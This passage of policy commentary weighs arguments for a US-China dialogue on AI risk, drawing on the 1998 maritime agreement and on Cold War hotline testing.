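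Former American officials defend the talks as a source of intelligence. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, said that dialogue gives the United States "visibility" into where China is going with AI. Without it, she said, Americans would be less able to understand China's weaknesses, let alone exploit them (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a good reason to disclose as little as possible.

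Other supporters emphasise dangers to both countries. Sun argues that an alert system does not require strategic trust, because it rests on "shared vulnerabilities". His Tsinghua colleague Xiao (2026) also wants practical cooperation alongside competition, in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. An expert quoted in China Daily, a state newspaper, said such cooperation "is not a concession". If Chinese officials adopted that view, they would have less reason to cut off contact in protest.

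In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the experience of the 1998 maritime agreement. They find that the two countries can sustain regular, narrow talks that are useful to both sides. The maritime agreement partly supports this finding, since it has lasted 28 years and its talks resumed after China suspended them. But the suspension came during one of the tensest periods over Taiwan in decades, when the talks might have been most useful.

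Regular tests could show before a crisis whether the AI channel has the same weakness. American and Soviet operators tested their hotline every hour, often with passages from literature. Washington and Beijing could also exchange test messages without revealing anything about their models, and either side would soon notice if the other stopped answering.
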